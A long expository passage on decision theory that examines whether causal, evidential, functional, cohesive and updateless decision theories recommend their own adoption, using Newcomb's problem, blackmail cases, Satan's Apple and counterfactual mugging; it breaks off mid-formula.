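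The opposite reply is that the theory applies to ordinary choices but not to the choice of a decision rule. Pettigrew and colleagues answer that the theory's proponents present it as universal, with only probabilities and utilities mattering. Any choice between policies has the same probabilities and utilities as some ordinary choice between lotteries, so a defender would have to explain why the theory applies to the lotteries but not to the policies.

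A defender can also question how the agent updates her beliefs. She would carry out her preferred policy if she changed her credences on learning which problem she faced. In the worked example, she would gamble only if 3 × R(p) were greater than 1, so she would have to raise her credence in winning from 0.5 to above 0.577. But learning that she has a choice to make gives her no evidence about whether she will win. Pettigrew and colleagues acknowledge this response but think it has a serious drawback.

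A more serious limitation is that the results depend on how the agent's probabilities are spread over the problems she might face. An agent who is certain which problem she will face always approves of whatever rule she uses, and the Allais construction needs carefully chosen probabilities. How much this matters depends on which of Pettigrew's arguments for the test one accepts. The argument from contradiction needs only one agent whom the rule forbids to use it, because a correct rule gives correct verdicts to everyone. If a rule is instead a tool judged by its performance, failures under contrived conditions count for little, and the calculations with many different spreads become the important evidence. Those calculations cover a fair range of cases, but only for problems with two options and two states, and only some families of risk functions.

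Critics of expected utility theory can also object that the test favours it. Pettigrew wanted to avoid the stalemate between those who trust Allais's choices and those who trust the Independence Axiom. But if every violation of the axiom leads to a failure somewhere, anyone who already rejects the axiom may see the test as another way of asserting it. Still, the test shows something new, which is that such a person would sometimes pay to prevent herself from following her own rule. The question of whether that is irrational, or only what we should expect of someone who cares about risk, is close to the original disagreement.

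Maximin's success also shows that passing the test does little to support a rule. Maximin passes even though it requires a person to take £1 for sure over a gamble with a 99% chance of £10 trillion and a 1% chance of 99p.

These results all assume that the agent's choice has no bearing on which state is actual. Pettigrew's theorem therefore concerns expected utility maximisation in Savage's form, and he leaves open whether CDT and EDT recommend themselves. Pettigrew and colleagues suggest that a correct theory should not recommend a policy and forbid the acts that belong to it, at least when the choice of policy neither affects the problems the agent will face nor gives evidence about them. Newcomb's problem doesn't meet that condition, because a predictor may respond to the rule the agent adopts.

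## Causal and evidential decision theory, tested on themselves

Adopting a decision rule settles an agent's later acts, and when a predictor responds to the rule she uses, it can also change what is in the boxes when she reaches them. CDT and EDT both fail to recommend their own adoption in some problems of this kind, and whether CDT does so can depend on whether the predictor has already examined the agent.

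### What a CDT agent would pay to change

Suppose a CDT agent learns on Monday that a predictor will examine her on Tuesday and offer her Newcomb's two boxes on Wednesday. The predictor correctly identifies 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. On Monday the agent can pay to become someone who will take one box. Her disposition on Tuesday helps cause the prediction, so under CDT the effect of the change on the contents of the opaque box counts. She expects $990,000 if she changes, and $11,000 if she stays as she is and takes both boxes. Under CDT, she should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 to change.

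By Tuesday evening the predictor has filled the boxes and left. Under CDT, she now treats the contents as fixed, so she calculates that the change would lose her $1,000 and would refuse it even if it were free. She still wants the same things, and she still thinks the predictor is right 99% of the time.

For a predictor with accuracy q, the change is worth (2q − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000 on Monday. That is $799,000 at 90% accuracy and zero at 50.05%. EDT switches from taking two boxes to taking one at the same accuracy, because on Monday the agent's choice also causes the correlation that EDT counts as evidence.

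This doesn't mean that she would want to follow EDT. *Functional Decision Theory* contrasts Newcomb's problem with an imaginary world where smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them lung cancer. If a CDT agent is offered binding commitments in advance, she will gladly accept one to take a single box but reject one to give up smoking, because giving up would not remove the lesion. On the usual account, she would give up smoking if she followed EDT.

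### The successor rule that CDT recommends

Now let her choose any rule at all. It is noon on Monday, and she expects to meet two predictors, each right 99% of the time. One examined her last week, and the other will examine her tomorrow. If p is her credence that last week's predictor left her the million, CDT values three of the possible rules as follows:

| Rule | From last week's predictor | From tomorrow's predictor |
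|---|---|---|
| Always take both boxes | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Always take one box | p × $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Take both from last week's predictor, one from tomorrow's | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $990,000 |

The rule in the bottom row does at least as well as the others in each column, so CDT recommends it. She can reason the same way about any similar problem by asking whether the prediction will depend causally on what she is like after noon on Monday. If it will, her choice of a rule helps to produce the prediction, and she does best with a rule that takes one box. If it won't, she must treat the prediction as fixed, and she does best with a rule that takes both. The date of the prediction doesn't matter in itself, so a predictor who works next month from last week's brain scan belongs in the left-hand column.

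*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes this successor in general terms. If an agent can rewrite herself at a time t, CDT advises her to become an agent who chooses, from then on, whatever would have been best by causal reasoning from the standpoint of t.

Their example is an agent who will play a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of herself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before the copying, a CDT agent will turn herself into a cooperator, because the copy will then be a cooperator too and she will get 2 instead of 1. After the copying, she will refuse to make the same change. If her credence that the copy will cooperate is p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1.

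Her preferences are the same at both times. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that maximising expected utility by a given set of preferences does not determine which act is best, because one also needs a method for working out what would happen if the agent acted differently. Her preferences therefore can't settle whether she was right before the copying or after it.

The successor rule has a stability that CDT lacks. An agent who adopts it at noon on Monday will keep judging later proposals from the standpoint of that moment, from which the rule still looks best. But the date is arbitrary, and it affects how the agent acts. If two CDT agents rewrite themselves a week apart and a predictor examines both in between, they will treat that predictor differently.

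The result also limits a claim of Yudkowsky's. He imagines an agent called Gloria, who always makes the choice that it is most beneficial to be disposed to make, and argues that a CDT agent who foresees Newcomb-like problems would turn herself wholly into Gloria. This is true only of problems in which the predictor has not yet examined the agent when she rewrites herself. If the predictor examined her last week, before the rewriting, her successor will take both boxes, whereas Gloria would take one. If that predictor also foresaw the rewriting, the successor will usually find the opaque box empty.

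### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein constructed a case called Retro Blackmail to show how much the successor rule can cost. A researcher has the original source code of a wealthy artificial agent and can use it to predict perfectly what the agent will do. He can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million. He is cautious, and will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. After he obtains the code, but before he decides, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself so that it will refuse. Its losses, in millions of dollars, are:

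| | Researcher expects payment | Researcher expects refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Remain willing to pay | 100 | 0 |
| Commit to refusing | 150 | 0 |

The researcher's expectation comes from the agent's original code, which the agent can't change retroactively. CDT therefore treats that expectation as fixed, so committing to refuse is never better than not committing and is sometimes worse. Under CDT, an agent certain that the researcher expects payment should pay any sum below $50 million to avoid the commitment. Soares and Fallenstein put the figure at $49 million. The agent then pays the researcher as well. An agent whose original code would lead it to commit would lose nothing, because the researcher would foresee the commitment and not release the virus.

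Even before the researcher obtains its code, a CDT agent will not commit to refusing blackmail from people who may later study its original version, because that version already exists. If the researcher were going to study the modified version instead, CDT would recommend the commitment.

In Retro Blackmail, a CDT agent endorses its own rule. Once its code exists, it approves of paying, both beforehand and when the demand arrives. The complaint is that it ends up poorer than another agent would. A causal decision theorist can answer that the other agent is safe because of the code it started with, not because of its later choice. But the case undermines the hope that an agent with a bad rule will correct it if free to do so. Soares and Fallenstein, who want to know how to build machines that decide well, conclude that designers can't simply leave the choice of a decision theory to the machine.

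### EDT with transparent boxes

In the original Newcomb's problem EDT approves of itself, because it values both the act and the policy of taking one box at $990,000. Gibbard and Harper's variant, in which both boxes are transparent, separates the two. Suppose the predictor, still 99% reliable, puts in the million if and only if he expects the agent to take one box on seeing it there. Once she has looked, her choice can tell her nothing more about the contents. EDT then advises her to take both boxes, for $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't. But before she looks, EDT values her possible policies like this:

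| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Take both boxes whatever she sees | 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 |
| Take one box whatever she sees | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 |
| Take one box if she sees the million, otherwise both | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |

An EDT agent will carry out the policy worth $11,000, so EDT does not recommend itself here, as Meacham points out. CDT fails in the same way if the agent evaluates the policies before the predictor examines her.

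Gibbard and Harper used the case differently. In their story, a million people have taken part, and 1% found the million dollars. Only a hundred of those ten thousand also took the $1,000 they could see. The rest say that if they were the sort to take it, they wouldn't be millionaires. Gibbard and Harper find it absurd to leave the $1,000 behind, and conclude that the wealth of one-boxers proves nothing about what is rational. Yudkowsky objects that they are judging a rule by how closely its choices match a theory they already hold, instead of by what happens to the people who follow it. We don't have to decide between them to apply the self-recommendation test, because the EDT agent's policy is $979,000 behind by EDT's own measure.

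EDT also fails in cases where CDT does well. In an example Meacham takes from Arntzenius, the Yankees and the Red Sox will play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. Either way, EDT favours the Red Sox, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. So she always backs the weaker team and can expect to lose $7 over the series. A CDT agent ignores the predictor, always backs the Yankees and can expect to win $7. Before the series starts, EDT also ranks the policy of backing the Yankees higher, so the EDT agent would pay up to $14 not to hear the predictions.

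The same thing happens, with a larger loss, in Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail. An agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. He sends a message asking for $100 million if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would not. On receiving the message, an EDT agent reasons that paying would show that there is no scandal and refusing would show that there is one, so it pays. Yet a policy of paying has an expected cost of 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million, while a policy of refusing has an expected cost of 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. Before the message arrives, EDT itself ranks refusing far above paying. A CDT agent refuses because paying would not prevent a scandal.

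Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Eells's defence of EDT doesn't help in this kind of case. Under EDT, the agent should still pay even if it knows its own beliefs and desires perfectly and knows that it is going to pay.

### Satan's Apple

CDT can also fail to recommend itself when nobody is predicting anything. Meacham's example is Satan's Apple, from a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, of sizes 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. He offers Eve the first piece after one minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so he has offered her every piece by the end of the second minute. Each piece is worth its size to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10 to her.

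Suppose accepting one piece has no effect on whether she accepts the others. Then she should accept the first piece. If she is going to accept infinitely many of the rest, refusing this one won't prevent her expulsion, and if she isn't, accepting it won't get her expelled. Either way she gains 1/2. The same argument applies to every other piece, so she accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have ended up with 0 by refusing everything, and almost 1 by stopping after a hundred pieces.

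CDT ranks the policy of stopping after a hundred pieces far above the policy a CDT agent will carry out. No policy is best, because stopping one piece later is always slightly better. Meacham allows for this by counting any policy close enough to the upper limit as permissible. EDT gives the same advice if Eve's choices are also evidentially independent of one another.

A causal decision theorist can say that the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. That reply doesn't work for Eve, because Satan rewards or punishes her only for what she eats. But no one will ever face an infinite series of offers, and a critic might blame the difficulty on the infinity. Reed Richter's traveller, who walks back and forth in the desert because he always expects Death to be in the city ahead, meets a similar difficulty in finitely many steps, though his case, like Newcomb's, involves a predictor.

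### The inability to bind oneself

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne did not think Satan's Apple counts against the usual decision rules. In a passage Meacham quotes, they say that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind." If Eve could irrevocably commit herself at the first offer, following CDT would lead her to commit to some large finite number of pieces. On their view, her expulsion shows how useful this ability would be and is no evidence that her reasoning is at fault.

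Meacham generalizes their remark into the principle that a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Agents can bind themselves, in his sense, if they have extra options that each take them directly to the outcome of some complete policy. Willpower is not enough, because an agent with perfect willpower who plans only what CDT permits at each step will still plan to eat the whole apple.

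The principle would answer the objection that both rules fail to recommend themselves. An EDT agent with these extra options would commit to taking one box before looking into the transparent boxes, and to betting on the Yankees before hearing any predictions. Richter's traveller would pick a city and commit to walking there.

The ability to bind oneself would also help EDT more than CDT in the dispute over whose followers get rich. EDT agents would no longer lose in the cases that EDT's critics use against it, but CDT agents would still lose in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born. A CDT agent who can bind herself will still take both boxes in that case, because no commitment she makes can affect the prediction, and she can expect to get about $1,000. CDT nevertheless recommends itself to this agent, because it never advises her to do anything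 but take both boxes.

Meacham rejects the principle. He argues that giving Eve extra options changes the problem, and that how well a rule does in the new problem is irrelevant to how badly it does in the old one. He compares this to a defence of CDT in the case of a man who must choose between two cities to avoid Death. If the man could toss a coin that Death can't predict, he would have a 50% chance of surviving and a stable choice. But this replaces a problem in which he is almost certain to die with one in which he has an even chance. Being omniscient would also help him, but that doesn't excuse a rule for giving bad advice to people who aren't omniscient.

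He accepts a weaker principle, on which a bad result is excusable if no rule could avoid it without the agent binding herself in advance. This doesn't help CDT or EDT, because other rules do avoid these results. Under one such rule, the agent does, roughly, whatever she would have bound herself to do at the outset. This rule has drawbacks too, since its evidential version requires her to leave behind $1,000 that she can see.

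A defender of CDT might turn Meacham's objection against the self-recommendation test by arguing that an agent who can choose the rule for all her later decisions also has an option that Eve lacks, and so faces a different problem. Meacham's definition avoids part of this difficulty because it depends only on how a rule ranks policies, whether or not the agent can adopt one. But the defender could still deny that a policy's high rank is a reason to carry it out one step at a time.

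### Spohn's causal case for one-boxing

Spohn, in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, argues that CDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, so its defenders don't need the excuse that the predictor rewards irrationality. He had defended two-boxing since 1976 but came to think that this common excuse sounded self-pitying.

Spohn argues that since the predictor succeeds, and the act and the prediction don't cause each other, something must cause both. Eells placed this common cause behind the agent's beliefs and desires, which is why he thought that even EDT recommends taking both boxes. Spohn suggests instead that the common cause is the agent's decision, by which he means the whole state of belief, desire and intention that produces the act. If she is in this state early enough, it also helps to produce the prediction. Deciding on one box then has an ordinary causal expected value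 of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for deciding on both.

Spohn thinks the argument is clearer in the toxin puzzle, where someone offers a fortune for intending to drink a toxin. If a person decides before midnight to drink it, her decision causes both the reward and the drinking. In his view, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so she drinks the toxin when the time comes. He does not advise acting on correlations in general. If a gene causes both a desire to smoke and lung cancer, and smoking is harmless, he thinks people who want to smoke should do so. If the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational person would not have it.

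Spohn's account faces a difficulty because an agent in Newcomb's problem may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to taking one box all along without having thought about it, much as people have long believed there are no polar bears in Africa without ever considering the question. He admits that this sounds strange and calls it the only weak part of his account.

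This is a serious weakness. If she is already committed, she has no choice left to make, and if she isn't, nothing she decides now can cause the earlier prediction, so the usual causal argument for taking both boxes applies. Two-boxers have always agreed that it is better to be committed before the prediction is made, which is why a CDT agent would pay $979,000 on Monday. To conclude from this that she should take one box on Wednesday, Spohn has to assess the decision and the act together, whereas Parfit, for one, insisted on assessing a disposition separately from the acts it leads to. If Spohn is right to combine them, a CDT agent would endorse CDT in Newcomb's problem, since it gives the same advice before and after the prediction.

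### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares designed functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent takes one box even if she has never heard of the problem. An FDT agent regards her decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. She asks which output would lead to the best outcome.

The idea depends on a relation that *Functional Decision Theory* calls subjunctive dependence. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both give 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a good predictor has a model of the agent that computes the same function she does. If F is her decision function and x is what she has observed, FDT values an act a at

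E(V | do(F(x) = a)).

Here V is the value of the outcome, and "do" means that the agent imagines F returning a, with everything that depends on F changing to match. A CDT agent imagines only her physical act changing, so the prediction stays the same. In Newcomb's problem, the FDT agent imagines a box that is 99% likely to be full if F returns "one box" and 99% likely to be empty if F returns "both", so she takes only that box.

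FDT differs from EDT when a correlation has a source other than the agent's decision function. A lesion doesn't compute anyone's decision function, so an FDT agent who enjoys smoking will smoke. She likewise refuses to pay in cases like Evidential Blackmail, since her decision has no bearing on whether there is a scandal. But with transparent boxes she leaves the $1,000, even when she can see the million. She reasons that if her decision function returned "both" on seeing the million, she would probably not be seeing it.

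In another blackmail case, paying costs $1,000 and ignoring the threat costs $1,000,000. The blackmailer sends his letter only if he expects the agent to pay. Suppose there is a 0.09% chance that he wrongly expects payment from someone who would refuse. FDT compares the certain loss of $1,000 from being an agent who pays with the expected loss of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 from being one who refuses. It therefore recommends refusing, even when the agent has the letter in her hand and knows that refusing will cost her $1,000,000. If the chance of error were above 0.1%, FDT would recommend paying.

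A commenter on the online essay *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* proposed that CDT could get similar results in a Prisoner's Dilemma between copies if the agent deleted impossible outcomes from the table. Since the copies can't act differently, she should consider only the outcomes in which they act alike. The reply was that somebody has to specify which outcomes to delete, and that in many problems the outcome is very unlikely rather than impossible. FDT relies on subjunctive dependence to specify which outcomes go together, and how reliably.

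### Whether functional decision theory recommends itself

Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT is "so far as we know, reflectively stable in fair problems", and they support this with a series of examples. In one, an FDT agent who has received the blackmail letter considers switching to CDT just long enough to pay. She decides against it because she imagines that if her decision procedure told her to switch, the blackmailer would have foreseen this and been more likely to send the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares also say they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

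This is weaker than Pettigrew's theorem about expected utility maximisation, which covers every rival rule and every list of problems that meets its conditions. A similar theorem for FDT would need an exact account of what depends on the decision function, and nobody had one when Yudkowsky and Soares wrote. They list how to discover these dependencies as one of the main open questions.

Soares and Fallenstein explain why the account is hard to give. Two programs may compute the same function in different languages, or one may only approximate the other. An opponent who matches the agent's choice 80% of the time is connected with her decision in some way, but it is unclear how to represent such connections in general. It is also hard to reason about what would happen if a function returned something it does not return. If a fixed program always returns "low", then "this program returns high"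 is a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. As a result, one formal version of the idea, which searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, can rank a worse option as the best one available to such a program.

They also describe a game in which good prediction seems to be a handicap. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If they add up to 10 or less, each player gets her own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. A human has heard that her opponent, who follows an updateless rule closely related to FDT, is an excellent predictor. She writes 9, expecting the opponent to foresee this and write 1, and the opponent does. The opponent might have done better by always writing 5, but only if the human would have known about it. If the human relied on a vague reputation that wouldn't change with the opponent's rule, she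 would still have written 9, and the opponent would have got nothing instead of $1. To prove that FDT recommends itself, one would have to establish whether the human's choice depends on the opponent's rule.

### Fair problems

No decision rule can recommend itself in every possible problem if its user values money. If a mind reader will pay $1,000,000 tomorrow to everyone who doesn't use a particular rule, that rule will recommend switching to another one today. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a mind reader who pays only followers of EDT, and another who pays only people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Failing in cases like these can't disqualify a rule without ruling out CDT, EDT and FDT alike, so the test has to be limited to a restricted class of problems.

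Yudkowsky's class consists of the decision-determined problems, in which it makes no difference how the agent arrives at her choice. Within this class he can prove something about Gloria:

1. In a decision-determined problem, each disposition to choose leads to the same outcome, or the same chances of outcomes, for everyone who has it.
2. Gloria knows which disposition leads to which outcomes, and has the one with the highest expected utility.
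3. Any other rule gives its user some disposition in the same problem, and Gloria's is at least as good.
4. So no change of rule would benefit her.

The proof is sound, but it follows almost immediately from Yudkowsky's definition of Gloria as the best agent for these problems. CDT has a matching guarantee for the narrower class of action-determined problems, where only acts already performed affect the outcome. In each case, the rule considers exactly the features of the agent that can affect the outcome. The proof also concerns Gloria, who has full knowledge of the problem, and doesn't settle whether a general rule such as FDT would always choose as she does.

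Gibbard and Harper, and Lewis, thought that Newcomb's problem treats rational people unfairly. Yudkowsky considers a general form of this objection, which is that people make decisions to bring about good results by acting, so a problem that attaches other results to the way they decide is like one that pays them to believe that the sky is green. He answers with Parfit's traveller in the desert. The driver may leave the traveller there simply because she is unwilling to spend $20 on food and petrol to rescue someone who won't pay her the $100 he promises. She need not want to punish anybody's reasoning. People do try to guess one another's intentions, and some, like the psychologist Paul Ekman, have learned to read faces very well.

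A causal decision theorist may reply that in practice people rely on reputation, which depends on past acts and so gives a CDT agent a reason to behave well. Yudkowsky answers that reputation gives no such reason if the number of encounters is known. In the last of five rounds of Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent has no reputation to protect and will take both boxes. The predictor can work this out, so the agent has nothing to gain by taking one box in the fourth round either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

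Yudkowsky also claims that even the slightest ability to predict, an advantage of 0.0001 over chance, makes CDT's calculations wrong. This error may seldom change what anyone does. If the predictor is right 50.01% of the time, becoming a one-boxer before the prediction gains $200 in expectation but gives up $1,000, a net loss of $800, so a CDT agent and Gloria both take two boxes. The error matters more when the agent chooses a quantity, such as how much money to invest, because a small error can then change the choice slightly.

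The appeal to real life creates a difficulty for the restriction to decision-determined problems. As Yudkowsky acknowledges, a real driver's guess depends on more than what the traveller will do. Some people may blush more easily because of the way they reason, and others sincerely but wrongly believe that they will pay. The problem is then not strictly decision-determined, so the argument about Gloria does not apply. The proof assumes ideal predictors, but the argument that such problems matter relies on human beings whose responses the proof does not cover.

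A deeper objection to combining this restriction with the self-recommendation test is that an agent choosing a rule for her future has credences about all the problems she may face, including unfair ones. If she expects to live among people who penalise users of FDT, she has a reason to give up FDT, even if the penalty is unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the restriction by distinguishing the claim that agents have no say in which procedure they implement from the claim that they have no say in what they do. This is a good reason not to blame an agent for losing when she is stuck with her rule, but in the rule-choice problem she chooses which procedure to implement.

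## When, and with what beliefs, the agent reflects

A CDT agent who would pay $979,000 on Monday to become a one-boxer won't do it even for free on Tuesday evening, although only the time has changed. An agent can also change her mind about a rule because she has learned something. So we can't say whether she would endorse a rule on reflection until we specify when she reflects and what she believes then.

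### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, concerns an imaginary being called Omega, which never lies and can work out what anyone would do in any situation. Omega tells an agent that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100. It adds that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given her $10,000, provided that she would have paid on tails. She had never heard of the game before, she won't meet Omega again, and nothing else depends on her answer.

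| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who would pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Someone who would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, being someone who would pay $100 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After the coin lands tails, the $10,000 for heads is no longer available, and paying just costs $100.

If the agent had known about the game in advance, she could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if she refused to pay Omega. She would have been glad to sign it, because it would cost her nothing as long as she then paid Omega. Nesov rules this out by having her learn about the game and her loss at the same time.

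Under both CDT and EDT, she should keep her money after tails, because paying would neither cause anything good nor be evidence of anything good. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference entry on LessWrong, adds that under either rule she would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand to pay. For CDT, this is true only if Omega's prediction depends causally on what she is like from that moment on. The case is therefore hard because her judgment before the toss conflicts with her judgment after it, not because of the dispute over causation and evidence.

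The case can be changed so that the agent can receive the $10,000 after paying. Suppose Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and afterwards gives her $10,000 if she would also have paid on the other side. Someone who would pay in either case is certain to gain $9,900, while someone who would always refuse gets nothing. This seems a strong argument for paying, but EDT also recommends paying, without any appeal to an earlier standpoint, if the agent expects to treat heads and tails alike. She can then take her payment as evidence that she would have paid on the other side. To remove this evidence, we would have to make the two sides less alike, for instance by having Omega ask for $200 on tails.

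### What "before the toss" leaves open

Even if we agree that the agent should reflect before the toss, whether she should want to be someone who pays Omega depends on what she believes then. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines a second being, No-mega, which asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let p be the agent's credence that she will meet No-mega instead of Omega. Being someone who pays Omega has an expected value of (1 − p) × $4,950, and being someone who refuses has an expected value of p × $10,000. She should want to be someone who pays only if p is below about 0.33.

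If she starts out thinking that the two beings are equally likely, her opinion changes twice as she learns more:

| What she knows | Value of being a payer | Value of being a refuser |
|---|---|---|
| She will meet one of the two beings | $2,475 | $5,000 |
| She has met Omega, but not how the coin landed | $4,950 | $0 |
| She has met Omega, and the coin landed tails | −$100 | $0 |

One commenter in the thread replies that she can ignore No-mega, since Omega is standing in front of her and No-mega almost certainly doesn't exist. But this reply uses something she learned when Omega appeared. Another commenter asks, in effect, why she may use that knowledge but not the knowledge that the coin landed tails. Anyone who argues that she should pay because of the $4,950 has to explain why she should reflect from the position in the middle row of the table.

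*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) discusses where the 0.5 in the calculation comes from. Nesov specifies that the coin is deterministic, so someone who knew enough physics could have predicted tails before the toss. The 0.5 is the probability assigned by someone who has heard about the game but knows nothing that would help predict the coin. The agent in the story was never in that position, because Omega told her the result along with the rules. To take that position into account, we have to consider what she would have endorsed if she had learned the rules before the result.

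### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham proposes a rule that doesn't need the earlier self to have thought about the game. He calls it cohesive decision theory. It requires an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do at the outset, whether or not she ever had the chance to bind herself. Let ic be her initial credences and iu her initial utilities. The value of a policy CS is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w),

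where the sum runs over the possible worlds w. Here ic(w : CS) is her initial credence in w on the supposition that she acts in accordance with CS. We can read this supposition as an ordinary conditional probability or in a causal way, so the theory has an evidential and a causal version. The agent finds the policy with the highest value and performs the act that it assigns to her present problem.

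Suppose she initially gave some small credence q to meeting Omega and none to meeting No-mega. The expected value of a policy of paying is then q × $4,950 higher than that of refusing, so she should pay however small q is. But if she initially thought No-mega at least half as likely as Omega, she should refuse.

For Meacham, the agent's initial credences determine which policy is best, but what that policy requires of her now depends partly on her current credences, which reflect what she has learned since. A decision problem includes these current credences, so a policy can tell her to carry an umbrella when she is confident of rain and to leave it at home otherwise.

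Michael Bratman, Gauthier and Edward McClennen have proposed rules with similar effects, but theirs rely on plans or commitments that the agent has already made. Meacham's rule requires no foresight, willpower or earlier plan, so it applies directly to someone whom Omega takes by surprise.

The formula has an awkward feature, which is that it uses initial utilities. Somebody who once cared only about money and now cares about her friends would have to go on choosing as if only money mattered. Meacham therefore offers another version,

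CoEU₂(CS) = Σ cr(icᵢ) × [Σ icᵢ(w : CS) × u(w)].

In this version u is what she values now, and cr(icᵢ) is her present credence that her initial credences were icᵢ. The outer sum is there because she may have forgotten her initial credences. Like CDT and EDT, this version depends only on her present credences, utilities and options. His definition of a self-recommending rule assumes that rules have this form.

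Both versions imply that the alcoholic should go to her local bar even though she expects to give in and drink there. The rule requires her to take the first step of the best policy, however unlikely she is to take the next one. Meacham himself finds this counterintuitive, and most people would advise her to stay at home.

### Whose initial credences

Meacham considers three meanings of "initial credences". One is the first credences the agent ever had, but he finds this arbitrary, since it is hard to see why her first credences should matter more than her last. A newborn also probably has no credences about coins and predictors.

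Meacham prefers ur-priors, the credences an agent ought to have if she had no evidence at all. Objective Bayesians think that everyone ought to have the same ur-priors. Subjective Bayesians think that they may differ between people, so two people with the same evidence and wants might disagree about Omega because one starts out more inclined to expect No-mega. The remaining possibility, which Meacham credits to Dennis Whitcomb, is to use the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation, rather than credences from the agent's own past.

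This choice affects what the rule recommends. In one variant of Newcomb's problem that Meacham discusses, the agent's initial credences already encode the contents of the boxes. She never expected to get rich by taking one box, so even an EDT agent who can bind herself will take both. The evidential version of cohesive decision theory also recommends taking both if it uses the credences she actually began with, but it should recommend taking one if it uses ur-priors, which contain no information about particular boxes.

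### The objection that she should act on what she knows

Several people have objected to Meacham that an agent should choose acts that seem reasonable by her current credences, not her initial ones. He replies that the objection depends on what "reasonable" means. If a reasonable act is one that maximises expected utility in the standard way, the objectors are assuming that standard decision theory is correct, which is the point in dispute. If it is one that cohesive decision theory prescribes, then an agent who follows that theory already does what is reasonable by her current credences.

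The critic might instead be asking why anyone should believe cohesive decision theory. Meacham says we are justified in believing it to the extent that its prescriptions are intuitively correct, and he thinks it does better than standard decision theory in several cases, including Eve's, where following it keeps her in Eden.

His answer to the original complaint identifies a premise that the critic needs and he rejects, but it doesn't show that the premise is false. Once the defence rests on intuitions about cases, the alcoholic in the bar counts against it. Relying on intuitions also undercuts the appeal of the self-recommendation test, which was that it might settle disputes that intuitions could not.

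### Updateless decision theory

The computer engineer Wei Dai arrived at a similar rule by asking how to program a machine that makes decisions. *Timeline of decision theory* dates his post *Towards a New Decision Theory* to 13 August 2009, five months after Nesov's, and notes that he had not yet named the rule updateless decision theory (UDT).

Dai considers a decision algorithm S that receives an input X, made up of all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output. He represents the world as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. The algorithm can't be sure which program that is, so its designer supplies a list of candidates and a utility function over the ways in which they might run. For each possible output Y, the algorithm estimates how all these programs would run if S returned Y on input X. It then returns the output with the highest value of

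Σ P_Y(E) × U(E),

where E is a list of complete histories, one for each program, and P_Y(E) is the probability of that list if S returns Y.

Dai's algorithm is called "updateless" because it doesn't update its probabilities on the input it receives. A Bayesian agent would assign zero probability to every world that doesn't fit the input. Dai's algorithm keeps those worlds in the sum, and can ignore one only if nothing in it depends on the output under consideration.

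In Dai's treatment of counterfactual mugging, the agent starts with $100. If it is an agent that pays after losing the toss, it ends with $0 if it loses and $10,100 if it wins, for an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it has $100 either way, so the difference is $4,950, as before. Dai assumes only that paying makes Omega sufficiently more likely to predict payment, so Omega needn't be perfect. With these sums, an increase of just over one percentage point is enough.

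Another of his examples shows that such an agent can still learn. An urn contains five red and five white balls, and before each draw the agent must state a probability that the next ball will be red. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders is to state the proportion of red balls among those left. After one red ball, the agent therefore states 4/9, exactly as an agent who updates would. The two kinds of agent act differently only when what an agent would do in one situation affects the outcome in another.

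The original algorithm chose an output only for the input it had received. A later version chooses a whole policy. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets it out as follows. Before any input arrives, the algorithm computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

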